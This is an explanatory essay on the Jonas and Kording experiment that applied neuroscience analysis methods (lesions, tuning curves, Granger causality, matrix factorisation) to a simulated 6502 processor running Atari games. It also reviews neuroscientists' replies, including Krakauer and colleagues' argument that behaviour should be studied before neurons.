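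The dates alone show that this is wrong. The 6502 went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong came out, so its designers could not have set any parts aside for the game. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and compare it with the results Lazebnik's biologists get by shooting at radios.

In the preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude the transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version they changed this to "uniquely necessary". The lesions show what happens when a transistor is faulty, which is enough to call it necessary. They provide no evidence about what the transistor is for, so it is a mistake to infer that it is responsible for the game.

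An invented example shows how a part with an ordinary job can seem specific to one game. In the 6502's decimal mode, each group of four bits stands for one decimal digit. When the chip adds 9 and 1 in this mode, plain binary addition gives 00001010. The last four bits stand for ten, which isn't a single digit, so the chip corrects the sum by adding 6. This gives 00010000, which reads as a 1 followed by a 0. Suppose the correcting circuit includes a transistor that, when held on, prevents the correction and has no other effect.

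Suppose game A adds 9 and 1 in decimal mode as it starts up and uses the answer to find the code that draws the screen, while games B and C add only in binary until a player scores. On the damaged chip, A gets 00001010 instead of 00010000, jumps to the wrong place and never draws a frame, while B and C start normally. The lesion study would list the damaged transistor as an "A transistor", although it has nothing to do with the characters, the rules or anything else that makes A a different game from B.

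The label also depends on which games the experimenter picked and how long they ran, even though the transistor does the same job in every case. If somebody played B until they scored, the transistor would be necessary for both A and B. If A's programmer had done that one sum in binary, damaging the transistor would not have affected any of the three games at start-up.

Jonas and Kording say that the transistors in their results implement simple functions such as full adders, though they don't trace the 186 one by one. Damage to an adder could stop only one game even though every game presumably uses it. A faulty gate can give the right output for most inputs, as in the NAND table, and one game may produce the inputs that give a wrong output during start-up while the others don't. So a selective result can come from a part that every game uses all the time, as well as from a part that most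 games leave idle, like the decimal corrector.

The lesions establish that a certain game will not draw its first frame when a given transistor is stuck on and nobody is playing. This is cleaner causal evidence than almost any from an animal, because the experimenters altered one part and nothing else. But the finding is very narrow and, as they acknowledge, unlikely to carry over to other games.

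The two large groups are no easier to interpret. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs may decode instructions, distribute the clock signal or move bytes around, and the lesions don't show which transistors do which job. The other 1,565 are not useless either. James notes that the Atari's version of the 6502 has its interrupt inputs permanently tied to the inactive setting. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current work to handle something urgent. Some of the circuitry that responds to these signals is therefore unused in every Atari game, but it could be essential in another computer. Damaging one part at a time can also miss parts that can replace each other, because the effect would appear only when they were damaged together.

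Jonas and Kording allow that a larger lesion, such as destroying the entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But they regard knowing where a function is located, at any scale, as only an early step toward understanding.

### How much depends on the first frame

The test of whether a game still worked was very coarse. According to James, the first visible pixels often appear after about 10,000 half-cycles, once the program has cleared its memory and sent the television a few synchronising signals. On a real Atari this takes about four thousandths of a second. The test therefore covered some setup and a single screen image.

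The runs probably stopped so early because longer ones would have taken too much computing time. Testing 3,510 transistors in each of three games takes 10,530 runs. At more than three hours per run, simulating ten seconds of game time for all of them would have taken one copy of the simulator about four years.

But the shortcut affects the counts. Damage that garbles the picture, adds up the score wrongly or crashes the game in its second frame counts as no effect. A stricter test, such as comparing every pixel over ten seconds with the output of an intact chip, could only shrink the group of 1,565. The group of 186 could grow or shrink. Some transistors would drop out because they would also cause smaller faults in the other two games, while some that now seem harmless would turn out to affect a single game. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers as facts about the chip, but the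 fallacy doesn't depend on them. In the invented example, B and C would match the intact chip pixel for pixel until somebody scored, so even a perfect measure of the picture at start-up would still pick out an "A transistor".

The coarse test also weakens one comparison between chips and brains. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster contrasts the chip with a 2018 experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on zebrafish larvae. These fish swim to hold their place when stripes move beneath them, as they would in a current. The researchers recorded nearly all the brain's neurons during this task, then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells with similar activity. The effects varied widely. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, but after damage to one area that researchers thought was important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

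Benster concludes that damage to neurons is more likely to change behaviour subtly, while computers either crash or run. He may well be right about brains, but the chip study is weak evidence for his claim about computers, because its test had only two outcomes and couldn't show a subtle change. If the zebrafish researchers had recorded only whether a fish swam at all, many of their lesions might have seemed to do nothing.

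A better choice of task would probably help more than a finer measure. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions could have meant more if the processor had repeated the same mathematical operation at every step. Their slides for a talk on the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, describe the problem as "Complex game instead of targeted instructions". *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (2017), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, similarly compares the experiment to damaging someone's brain and testing only whether they can still play Donkey Kong. It recommends testing the chip's general computing abilities instead.

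In the invented example, two short programs would be enough, one that adds in binary and one that adds in decimal. With the transistor damaged, every binary sum would still be right, but the decimal program would go wrong whenever a digit passed 9. An experimenter could then conclude that the transistor is needed for decimal sums that carry. This is close to the truth, though the lesion still wouldn't show that the circuit works by adding 6. But to write the two programs, the experimenter would first have to know that the chip has a decimal mode, which is in the 6502's manual. The brain has no manual, and Jonas and Kording think it extremely difficult, perhaps technically impossible, to produce a behaviour that requires only a single aspect of the brain.

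## Recorded activity: the second half of the chip experiment

For the other five analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip intact and recorded its activity while it ran the games. No neuroscientist has had recordings this good. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" counts each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, because many neuroscience methods expect spikes. The signals on the chip's internal wires were an alternative, but the paper likens recording them to measuring the voltage across a cell's membrane. A plot of ten transistors' spikes over a short stretch of Donkey Kong looks surprisingly like a recording from neurons. These ten were chosen because their spiking rate varied enough, which leaves out any transistor that switches steadily or hardly ever.

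### Transistors tuned to brightness

To plot the tuning curves, Jonas and Kording took the brightness of each pixel as it appeared on the screen and counted each transistor's spikes in the previous 100 timesteps. A transistor's curve showed its average count at each brightness. They used Space Invaders because its pixels were spread most evenly over the available brightness values.

A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, and others had more complicated curves. The paper shows five of them. Jonas and Kording know from the circuit that none of the five is directly related to the brightness of the pixel about to appear, and they think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

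The way an Atari draws its picture makes this plausible. The processor writes values into registers in the graphics chip, which turns them into colours, instead of sending pixels to the screen itself. To change the background on the next line, a program has to change those registers in time. According to the electronics blog Big Mess o' Wires, the processor has only 76 clock cycles for each line of the screen, and most instructions take between two and five. In the simulator port that tgjones describes in *Sim2600-CS*, a full line has 228 pixel positions, so three go by in each clock cycle.

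A timestep in the study is presumably half a clock cycle, which is how far the simulator advances at each step. In that case 100 timesteps are 50 cycles, during which the console draws 150 positions, or about two thirds of a line. A transistor therefore has almost the same spike count for a white pixel and the black one next to it. If its count still differs between bright and dark pixels, the difference must come mostly from something that changes more slowly, such as which part of the screen the program is working on.

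A game might draw a bright sky above dark ground. While drawing the sky, the program keeps writing new values to the graphics chip, and a certain transistor spikes at every write. While drawing the ground, the program mostly counts lines and the transistor seldom spikes, so its tuning curve rises with brightness. If the programmer swaps the two colours and changes nothing else, the curve falls with brightness, though the transistor does the same job.

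Some of the simple curves may mean even less than this. Each game uses only a few colours, and so only a few brightness values. If there were four, a transistor's four averages could come in 24 orders, eight of which make a curve with a single peak. About a third of all transistors would then show such a curve even if their averages were random, although most of these peaks might be small.

This test is harsher than the one Hubel and Wiesel applied to cells. An experimenter who chooses the angle of a bar can show every angle many times in random order, so nothing else changes systematically with the angle. The experimenters didn't choose the brightness of the pixels in Space Invaders, so other things could change along with it. The chip result applies most directly to studies that record an animal's natural behaviour and look for cells whose activity varies with it.

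Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves may make more sense in a brain, because the brain seems more strongly modular than the chip. A cell with a clear preference in a visual area is at least likely to be involved in vision. They add that this modularity may be an illusion, since careful studies of single areas have found very mixed responses.

### Weak pairs and strong groups

The second analysis follows the retina study by Schneidman and colleagues. Researchers divide a recording into short intervals and, for each one, write a 1 for every cell that spiked and a 0 for every cell that didn't. The resulting string is called a spike word. Jonas and Kording made spike words from the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders, using a random set of 64 transistors that spiked at close to the average rate.

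The transistors could not be modelled as independent, even though most pairs showed little or no correlation. Jonas and Kording tested independence with a shuffle that breaks up any coordination between transistors and leaves everything else unchanged. Their caption says they shuffled the transistors' labels, but relabelling can't change how many 1s a word contains, so they presumably combined values from different moments. The real words had a very different distribution of spike counts from the shuffled ones, and Jonas and Kording write that the assumption of independence "fails disastrously".

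Weak correlations can have this effect because a group contains so many pairs. If N units vary equally, each with variance σ², and every pair has the correlation ρ, then

variance of the sum = Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 64 units have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, the bracket is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15. The total therefore has more than four times the variance it would have if the units were independent. Yet the correlation would be almost invisible in a single pair, because one unit accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the other's variance.

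The units don't need to influence each other for this to happen. If each of the 64 units spiked independently in one interval out of ten, they would all be silent together about once in 850 intervals. Now suppose the units are still unconnected, but a shared signal switches at random between a busy state, in which each unit has a 16.7 per cent chance of spiking, and a quiet state, in which the chance is 3.3 per cent. The average rate is still one in ten, and the correlation between any two units is 0.05, but all 64 are now silent together about once in 17 intervals, fifty times as often as before.

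A processor has shared signals of this kind. The clock reaches a large part of the chip, and each instruction enables some circuits and disables others. The transistors are therefore coordinated, as the analysis indicates, but it would be a mistake to infer from the statistics what kind of interaction coordinates them. Jonas and Kording point out that transistors interact in a very simple way and still produce statistics remarkably like those of neurons.

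Work on neurons supports them here. A group of neurons can have correlations that can't be predicted from its pairs. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, found that a shared, fluctuating input is enough to produce strong correlations of this kind in model neurons, without any special mechanism. *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code* analyses how the activity patterns of retinal cells cluster, and acknowledges that nothing in the measured correlations is specific to the retina. Any population with similar firing rates and pairwise correlations would show the same collective state. If the retina and another part of the brain can produce the same statistics, those statistics can't reveal what either one is doing.

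### Rhythms in the regional averages

Jonas and Kording imitated local field potentials in five regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong. For each region, they added up the transistor switching, giving more weight to transistors near the region's centre, and smoothed the total over four timesteps. The regions were two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits (single-bit records such as the overflow flag), part of the registers, and part of the accumulator.

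The resulting signals looked "quite a bit like real brain signals". Each region had its own rhythms, which in a brain might count as a clue to what the region computes or how it communicates with others. The power of the signal also fell with frequency roughly as a power law,

P(f) = c / f^α,

where P is the power at frequency f, and c and α are constants. With α = 1, for example, doubling the frequency halves the power. Neuroscientists often take a power law as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, which means that a system settles by itself at the border between calm and runaway activity. The usual comparison is a sandpile, on which one more grain may set off a slide of any size. Jonas and Kording find it very hard to attribute this to a processor, which engineers designed to carry out instructions one after another.

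The rhythms on the chip come from loops, where a program spends much of its time. Each loop makes the same circuits switch again and again. At the console's clock speed, which 8bitworkshop's *Atari 2600/VCS* gives as 1.19 MHz, a loop of ten clock cycles repeats 119,000 times a second and produces a 119 kHz rhythm in the regions it uses. If the programmer adds a two-cycle instruction that does nothing, the rhythm drops to about 99 kHz. The circuits still work exactly as before, but a researcher who compared the two recordings might think the chip had entered a different state.

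Jonas and Kording call the particular frequencies and locations epiphenomena, by-products that play no part in the computation. But the chip's clock rhythm is essential, because the processor would stop without it. They note that oscillations in the brain may act as clocks too. A spectrum shows that a signal repeats, but it doesn't show whether the rhythm drives the computation or results from it. To find out, an experimenter would have to disturb the rhythm and see whether anything else changed.

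The analysis may also have contributed to the chip's resemblance to a brain. Jonas and Kording expected much sharper peaks in the chip's spectrum than they found. If they smoothed with a plain average over four half-cycles, they would have removed the sharpest peak, because any four consecutive half-cycles include two of each clock phase. Smoothing also weakens other fast rhythms, which helps make power fall as frequency rises.

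The spectra also cover a short range. Jonas and Kording calculated them from stretches of 256 samples, so the slowest rhythm they could resolve was at most 128 times slower than the fastest. The stretches are long enough to capture the 76-cycle rhythm of drawing a screen line, but far too short for the rhythm of a whole frame, which takes about 20,000 cycles. A roughly straight spectrum over two powers of ten would be weak evidence for a deep principle in any system.

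### Arrows between regions

Jonas and Kording used the same five regional signals for Granger causality, which compares two predictions of a signal Y. One uses only Y's own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + … + a₂₀Y(t − 20) + error.

The other adds the past of a second signal, X:

Y(t) = a₁′Y(t − 1) + … + a₂₀′Y(t − 20) + b₁X(t − 1) + … + b₂₀X(t − 20) + error.

If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the prediction errors without and with X, a common measure of the effect is ln(V₁/V₂). It is zero if X doesn't improve the prediction, and about 0.22 if X reduces the error variance by a fifth. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" uses the conditional version, in which both predictions also include the past of the other regions, so the measure reflects only what X adds to the information from those regions.

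For each game, Jonas and Kording cut the recordings into 100 one-millisecond pieces. They tried histories of 1 to 31 timesteps and chose 20, the point where a standard score, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra terms, levelled off. This is about ten clock cycles, or two to five typical instructions.

The result is a diagram with arrows between the regions, which anyone can check against the actual circuit:

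| Link | Result | Actual circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Found | Real |
| Decoder to registers | Found | Real |
| Registers to accumulator | Found | Real |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found for Donkey Kong | They work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Missing for Pitfall | Real |

This result is better than the study's overall verdict might suggest. Someone who knew nothing about the chip would correctly learn that the decoder influences other parts, which is fairly important. But they couldn't tell from the diagram that one arrow is false and another is missing.

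Jonas and Kording don't trace the two errors to a cause, but a processor can easily produce both. The two parts of the decoder respond to the same instruction. If one reacts slightly sooner, its past activity will help predict the other's activity even though no signal passes between them. The analysis can't correct for the instruction because it isn't among the five recordings. Neighbouring regions probably also share some transistors, since the weighting spreads over half a millimetre on a chip only a few millimetres wide.

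The analysis can miss a real link because the processor is so regular. Suppose a program waits by running a ten-cycle loop in which X sets Y on every pass. Y then repeats exactly every 20 timesteps, so its own past predicts it perfectly and leaves no error for X to reduce. The analysis finds no effect of X on Y, although X controls Y completely. The analysis can also miss a link that the program didn't use during the recording. For example, the 6502 has an instruction that copies the accumulator into the X register, but the wires that carry the copy are idle until a program executes that instruction.

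Even a correct set of arrows would not be enough to show what the processor is computing. The registers affect the accumulator whether the processor is adding, subtracting or copying, and Jonas and Kording stress how hard it is to infer the computations from such a coarse network.

### Six components for 3,510 transistors

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording first plotted the transistors' activity over a million timesteps of each game. They could see that some transistors were more active than others, and that the overall activity repeated in a pattern that differed between games. But a plot with 3,510 rows is too large to read transistor by transistor, so they used non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dimensionality reduction.

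The recording is a table of numbers, X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each timestep. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

X ≈ WH.

Closeness here means the smallest sum of squared differences between X and WH. With six components, W has 3,510 rows and six columns, and records how strongly each transistor takes part in each component. H has six rows and a column for each timestep, and records how active each component is over time. The activity of transistor i at time t is then approximately

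X(i, t) ≈ W(i, 1)H(1, t) + … + W(i, 6)H(6, t).

For 100,000 timesteps, the length they used, X holds 351 million numbers and the two smaller tables hold about 621,000 between them.

Suppose, for example, that transistors A and B are on in the first half of every clock cycle, and C is on in the second half. Over two cycles, the rows of X for A and B are both 1, 0, 1, 0, and the row for C is 0, 1, 0, 1. The factorisation can reproduce these rows exactly with two components, one shared by A and B and one for C, which match the two phases of the clock. It would group A and B together even if A were part of an adder and B part of the decoder, because it compares only when transistors are active.

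On the real chip, Jonas and Kording compared the six components from Space Invaders with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed a second clock signal that is high whenever the first is low. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. The two clock components are one discovery, split in two because the method doesn't allow negative numbers and so needs a separate component for each phase. A method that allowed them could have described both phases with a single component.

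Neuroscientists often find that a component tracks some variable and conclude that the variable matters to the brain. For the chip, this conclusion would be correct, since the processor depends on its clock and read-write signal. But knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers or decodes an instruction. In the preprint, Jonas and Kording add that much cruder recordings could probably have revealed both signals, because they affect the whole chip. Recording all 3,510 transistors may therefore have contributed little to the method's main success.

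Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons why the analysis found so little else. The recording covers only the start of the game. Its hundred thousand half-cycles last about 42 milliseconds on a real Atari, or two and a half frames, and a component can't reflect anything the processor didn't do in that time.

The method is also linear, so it explains activity as a sum of components in different proportions. The processor's arithmetic doesn't work this way. In the rightmost column of a binary addition, with no carry coming in, the sum bit is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, the sum bit is 1 half the time whether the first input is 0 or 1, and the same is true for the second input. The sum bit is therefore uncorrelated with either input, even though the two together determine it completely. A search of the recordings for signals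 that rise and fall with the sum bit would miss both inputs.

Finally, six components in parallel can't represent the chip's hierarchy of transistors, gates and adders.

### Choices made by hand

Several of these results depended on judgement. Jonas and Kording used six components because they found "by hand" that this number gave the most interpretable results. They compared the components with the known signals, giving 150 correlations, and displayed particularly interpretable ones. They measured how well a single-peaked curve fitted each transistor's tuning, but sorted the curves into simple and complex by eye.

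These choices mostly favoured the methods. Jonas and Kording looked for the number of components that gave dimensionality reduction its most interpretable results. They deserve credit for this, because Jonas describes the project's goal as highlighting deficiencies in the understanding that such techniques provide. If even the most interpretable components lead only to the clock and the read-write signal, the less interpretable ones are unlikely to explain the adder.

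They also had a labelled recording of the clock, which let them recognise it in a component. Without such a label, a neuroscientist who saw a component of brain activity rise and fall regularly would have to guess what it was.

The same choices weaken the study's other main claim, that the chip's results look surprisingly like a brain's. Ten transistors with suitably varied spiking and a few striking tuning curves are the examples most likely to remind a neuroscientist of neurons. The paper doesn't measure the similarity or compare the chip with a system that should look different, such as a set of random switches. The results show that something that works nothing like a brain can produce brain-like plots, but not how common such plots are on the chip.

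Choosing the best results also can't make up for a poor experiment. All five analyses used recordings of games that nobody was playing, and the last analysis used only the start of the recordings. A method that failed on these recordings might do better if the processor ran a well-chosen series of calculations.

### The verdict and the remedies

Jonas and Kording conclude that standard methods gave results surprisingly similar to those from real brains, but the results "stayed well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding". Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, objected in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* that computers as different as brains and chips naturally need different methods. But Jonas and Kording see little reason to assume that any of the methods would be more meaningful on a brain. Brains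 also contain many modules that can change how they respond, and a few important connections in a brain can matter more than most of its activity.

In the published version, but not the preprint, Jonas and Kording limit their verdict to the "naïve use" of the methods, and they write in their summary for general readers that many approaches fall short "when used naïvely". This narrower claim is easier to defend, since a careful neuroscientist would rarely rest a conclusion on one tuning curve or one Granger diagram. But they never say what a less naïve use would look like, and they also make broader claims. They suggest in the abstract that current methods may fall short regardless of the amount of data, and they end the discussion by saying that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with their current approaches. The experiment supports the narrower claim much better than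 the broader ones, because Jonas and Kording ran each method separately and never used one result to design the next experiment.

The published version also adds a paragraph of remedies. One is to isolate computations by controlling exactly which code the processor runs, which would help with recordings as much as with lesions. In the example of the sky and the ground, a researcher who could run the same writing loop with different colours would see at once that the transistor's activity tracks the writing rather than the colour. In the slides for their talk, Jonas and Kording similarly recommend improving tuning curves by running many programs and relating each transistor's activity to the instructions. For dimensionality reduction, they call for more data, many more different states and nonlinear methods. They wrote "No idea!" on the slide about how to make correlations, field potentials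 and Granger causality work.

A second remedy is better theory, which "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" presents as the one that could most obviously have helped. If the researchers had known that the microprocessor has adders, they could have searched for them, but without that idea the search would be hard to begin. The sum bit of an adder depends on three inputs together, and 3,510 transistors form about 7.2 billion groups of three. A researcher with no theory would have to guess both which group to examine and what kind of rule to look for. One who understood binary addition could feed in chosen numbers and look for a signal that is 1 exactly when an odd number of the three inputs are 1.

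But somebody has to come up with the theory. Jonas and Kording write that if the brain is simple, a person can guess a model, test it and eventually arrive at the right one. If it isn't simple, guessing may never work, because there are an enormous number of possible models and the existing data, most of which come from the methods they tested, do little to narrow them down.

Their third remedy is better analysis, such as methods that search for hierarchical structure or combine information from several processors. On the 6502, a hierarchical method might first group transistors into gates, then find the same arrangement of gates repeated eight times in a row, once for each bit of a byte. The result would be much closer to the textbook account than anything the five analyses produced. Comparing processors could help separate features that any working chip needs from those specific to one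 design.

Jonas and Kording didn't try any of these remedies on the chip, but they suggest using it to test them, and warn against fitting methods too closely to this one machine. Kording told Live Science that he was very positive about progress in neuroscience, and that the attention neuroscientists had paid to the work showed that the field at least had plans to overcome the problems. By then more than 80,000 people had viewed the preprint, and he said that many of them loved it and many hated it.

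## What neuroscientists replied

Jonas and Kording posted their preprint on 26 May 2016, and the first replies came within days. Some of the people quoted below cite experiments on animals or patients, and the rest rely on argument alone. None of them re-analysed the chip.

Many early readers simply accepted the lesson. Stephen Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, responded with an essay called "False functional inference" on his blog, The Elusive Self. In its opening, which Improbable Research reprinted in *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works*, he called the findings humbling for a neuroscientist, though perhaps no surprise to a chip designer. He judged most of the analyses either downright misleading or trivial. The "Donkey Kong transistor" is misleading, and a better control experiment would expose it. The component that follows the clock is a correct finding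 that explains little, so researchers would need to ask a better question.

*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on the linguists' blog Faculty of Language, appeared the day after the preprint. It recommends always trying a method on problems with known answers, and warns against over-interpreting the results of methods that fail on them.

In *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, Patrick Krauss and Achim Schilling, who study tinnitus, call the chip study's results a shock to the research community. They ask whether a tinnitus researcher could understand a microprocessor, but they don't run a new test of their own field's methods. They use the chip study to argue that researchers should build computer models that perform hearing tasks, such as recognising speech, and compare the models' internal activity with brain recordings. They expect to begin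 with deep neural networks. This would give tinnitus research more precise theories, but a network that recognises speech may be nearly as hard to explain as the brain areas it models.

The message also reached biologists outside neuroscience. *A dynamical perspective*, a paper on gene activity in single cells, suggests that its field is in a similar situation: it has learned a great deal about development and disease but often lacks a satisfying account of the networks that regulate genes. Such citations show that researchers found the study relevant to their own work, but they don't add evidence, because none of these writers repeated the test.

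Jonas lists coverage in outlets including The Economist and the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Communications of the ACM wrongly reported that the researchers had pried open a 6502 and attached connections to it; they worked entirely in simulation.

### A brain is not a chip

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with the study's point, but that brains and chips are "not really comparable". In his view, one group's failure to work out a microprocessor doesn't mean that a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. Terrence Sejnowski had made much the same objection, and neither cited an experiment.

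Jonas and Kording concede that brains differ from processors in many ways. Neurons are analogue, they work far more slowly than the processor but with much more parallelism, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. They agree that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they don't think these differences excuse the methods, because most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand.

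For noise and plasticity this is plainly right, since the chip never varies from run to run or reorganises itself around a damaged transistor.

Redundancy makes lesions in a brain harder to interpret, since destroying one of two cells that do the same job may change nothing. But it can make recordings easier to interpret. Suppose one neuron in ten carries some signal about the direction of a movement. A researcher who records 50 neurons at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If only one transistor out of 3,510 carries a certain sum bit, a random sample of 50 transistors has a 1.4 per cent chance of including it.

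Recording every transistor solves the sampling problem but doesn't remove the disadvantage. In dimensionality reduction, a signal in one transistor has almost no effect on the total error, while a signal shared by hundreds of units has a large one. This probably helps explain why the method found the clock and the read-write signal but no part of an adder. A brain that spreads its signals over many cells could therefore be easier to analyze with this method, though the method still wouldn't show how the cells compute anything.

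The answer is also weak on modularity. Jonas and Kording write that the chip's clearer architecture and smaller number of modules should make it easier to understand. But they also write that functional specialisation in a large mammalian brain far exceeds the processor's, and that in scale and specialisation the processor is closer to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, than to a mouse. Lesion studies depend on specialisation. The 6502 uses the same adder for scores, positions and memory addresses, so damaging the adder can't reveal a part that handles only scores. Damage to a human brain, however, sometimes leaves a person unable to recognise faces but otherwise able to see. Jonas and Kording point to mixed responses within single brain areas, which are a good reason for caution but don't show that the brain is as unspecialised as a general-purpose processor.

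They don't discuss another difference between the processor and a brain. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which an Atari reads from a cartridge. The lesions were all in the processor, so they could not have hit what differs between the games. An animal's brain holds both the machinery and whatever the animal has learned to do with it, so researchers who lesion a brain can at least reach what they are looking for, though they may not recognise it.

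Benster bases his contrast between brains and computers on a study in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of cells in zebrafish. Besides the graded effects on swimming, he notes that neurons whose activity is correlated with a task may or may not be necessary for it. He thinks a transistor whose activity is correlated with a program probably is necessary for that program. The zebrafish study supports his claim about neurons. Nobody has supplied evidence for his claim about transistors, because Jonas and Kording did not report whether damage to their tuned transistors stopped the game.

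Faculty of Language turns the whole objection around. If a digital chip produces recordings that look like a brain's, the post argues, then such recordings can't show that brains are not digital computers. This can be put in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(recordings | brain is digital) / P(recordings | brain is not digital).

If both kinds of system would produce such recordings equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. So the post is right that people who reject the computer view need other evidence. Its author believes that the brain must have a classical computing architecture, for reasons that come mainly from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, but the chip study doesn't support that view either.

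### Better experiments on the same chip

Other replies accept the comparison but criticise the experiments. Benster points out that Jonas and Kording left out direct stimulation. Vladimirov and colleagues also used this method, activating small groups of neurons and recording which others responded. Benster imagines doing this to a chip from the bottom up. An experimenter would vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then on a handful of transistors, which would reveal the logic gates, and then on a circuit such as an adder.

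This would work very well for a one-bit adder, since eight trials would give the complete truth table. None of the seven analyses in the chip study comes close to this.

Circuits with memory are more difficult, because their output also depends on what they already hold. The 6502's accumulator and its X, Y and S registers hold one byte each, so together they have about 4.3 billion possible states. Nobody could test them all, so the experimenter would need some idea of how the chip uses its registers. The experimenter would also need to know where a circuit begins and ends in order to stimulate it. Benster raises this problem himself. He thinks neuroscientists understand single neurons fairly well, but that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can describe the brain.

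Jonas and Kording came closer to stimulation than Benster suggests, since they "lesioned" each transistor by forcing it on. But they checked only whether the game drew its first frame. If they had recorded the rest of the chip after each change, they would have mapped what every transistor influences. Much of that map would have repeated the netlist, though it would also have shown which connections mattered while a game was running.

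Jonas and Kording also wanted tasks that isolate one computation, but they defend their use of games because such tasks are hard to find in neuroscience too. Even if somebody had been able to play the games, the input would have been a joystick and a few switches, which they compare to the reaching tasks that dominate much research on movement. They also note that graduate students learn the methods they used. They answer the complaint that they turned transistor switches into artificial "spikes" by saying that the spike is itself an approximate description of what a neuron does. For example, chemical signals can spread outside the connections between cells, and some computation may take place in a neuron's branches.

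This defence holds for poor neuroscience but not for all neuroscience. In the zebrafish experiment, the researchers could vary the movement of the stripes at will, and that one quantity drives one natural response. The fish's brain was surely doing other things at the same time, but the task is much closer to a single computation than the start-up of Space Invaders is.

### Behaviour before neurons

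*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, the best-known reply, came out in February 2017, a month after the published version of the chip study. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept that the analyses failed, and use the failure to argue that neuroscientists should first study what an animal does, break the behaviour into component processes, and propose rules that could produce it. They say the search for the neurons should come afterwards in most cases, because otherwise researchers may learn how to change a behaviour without understanding it.

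Parkinson's disease is one of their examples. Patients move slowly because they lose dopamine, and drugs that raise dopamine partly reverse this. These facts don't explain why less dopamine makes a person slower. In 2007 Krakauer and other researchers asked patients to reach for objects at various speeds. According to The Atlantic, the patients were as capable of moving fast as healthy people but unconsciously reluctant to do so. This suggested that dopamine affects how much effort a movement seems worth. A later team designed similar experiments for mice and found cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of a movement. When the researchers suppressed those cells, the mice moved less vigorously.

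Krakauer and colleagues make two criticisms of the chip study. The first is that ten seconds of a game with no player isn't behaviour. They reserve the word for activity that helps an animal survive in its natural surroundings, and they think the study treated behaviour as carelessly as most neuroscience does. The second is that the study would have failed even if somebody had played an entire game and the researchers had recorded every transistor and analysed the data with much better algorithms. They think the researchers would still have had no hypothesis about behaviour to test and no way to choose among countless patterns in the data. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including the positions, shapes and colours of the characters, the scoring and the response to the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets the game's requirements.

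Their best evidence that this order can work comes from the barn owl, which finds prey in the dark by sound. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. If the ears are a distance d apart and the sound comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is roughly

Δt = d sin θ / c,

where c is the speed of sound. With ears 6 centimetres apart and a sound 30 degrees to the right, the right ear is ahead by about 87 millionths of a second. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to use this difference. Each cell in a row receives a signal from both ears and fires only when the two arrive together. The signals travel along paths of different lengths, so each cell has its own built-in delay. The cell whose path from the right ear takes 87 millionths of a second longer than its path from the left will fire for this sound, and its place in the row indicates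 the direction. Anatomists and physiologists later found much of this arrangement in the owl. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recordings and anatomy alone would have led to such a full explanation.

Later findings in gerbils limit the argument somewhat, because gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit. Researchers learned what to look for by analysing the task, but they needed recordings from gerbils to discover that the animals don't use Jeffress's solution.

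The engineer who studies the game has the same problem. The original arcade machine ran Space Invaders on an Intel 8080, which has a different design from the 6502. The game plays much the same on both machines, so analysing it would reveal very little about which processor was inside. The analysis would be a good start on explaining the program, but to explain the processor, the engineer would need to study what the processor does, which is carry out instructions. She might notice, for example, that the same byte from memory leads to an addition in every game. Krakauer and colleagues are probably right that a hypothesis of this kind has to come before the data can mean much, but they should have chosen the behaviour of the processor rather than that of the game.

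Jonas and Kording also want better theory, but they are sceptical of existing large-scale theories of the brain. They write that it would be quite impressive if any of them matched the human brain to a reasonable degree.

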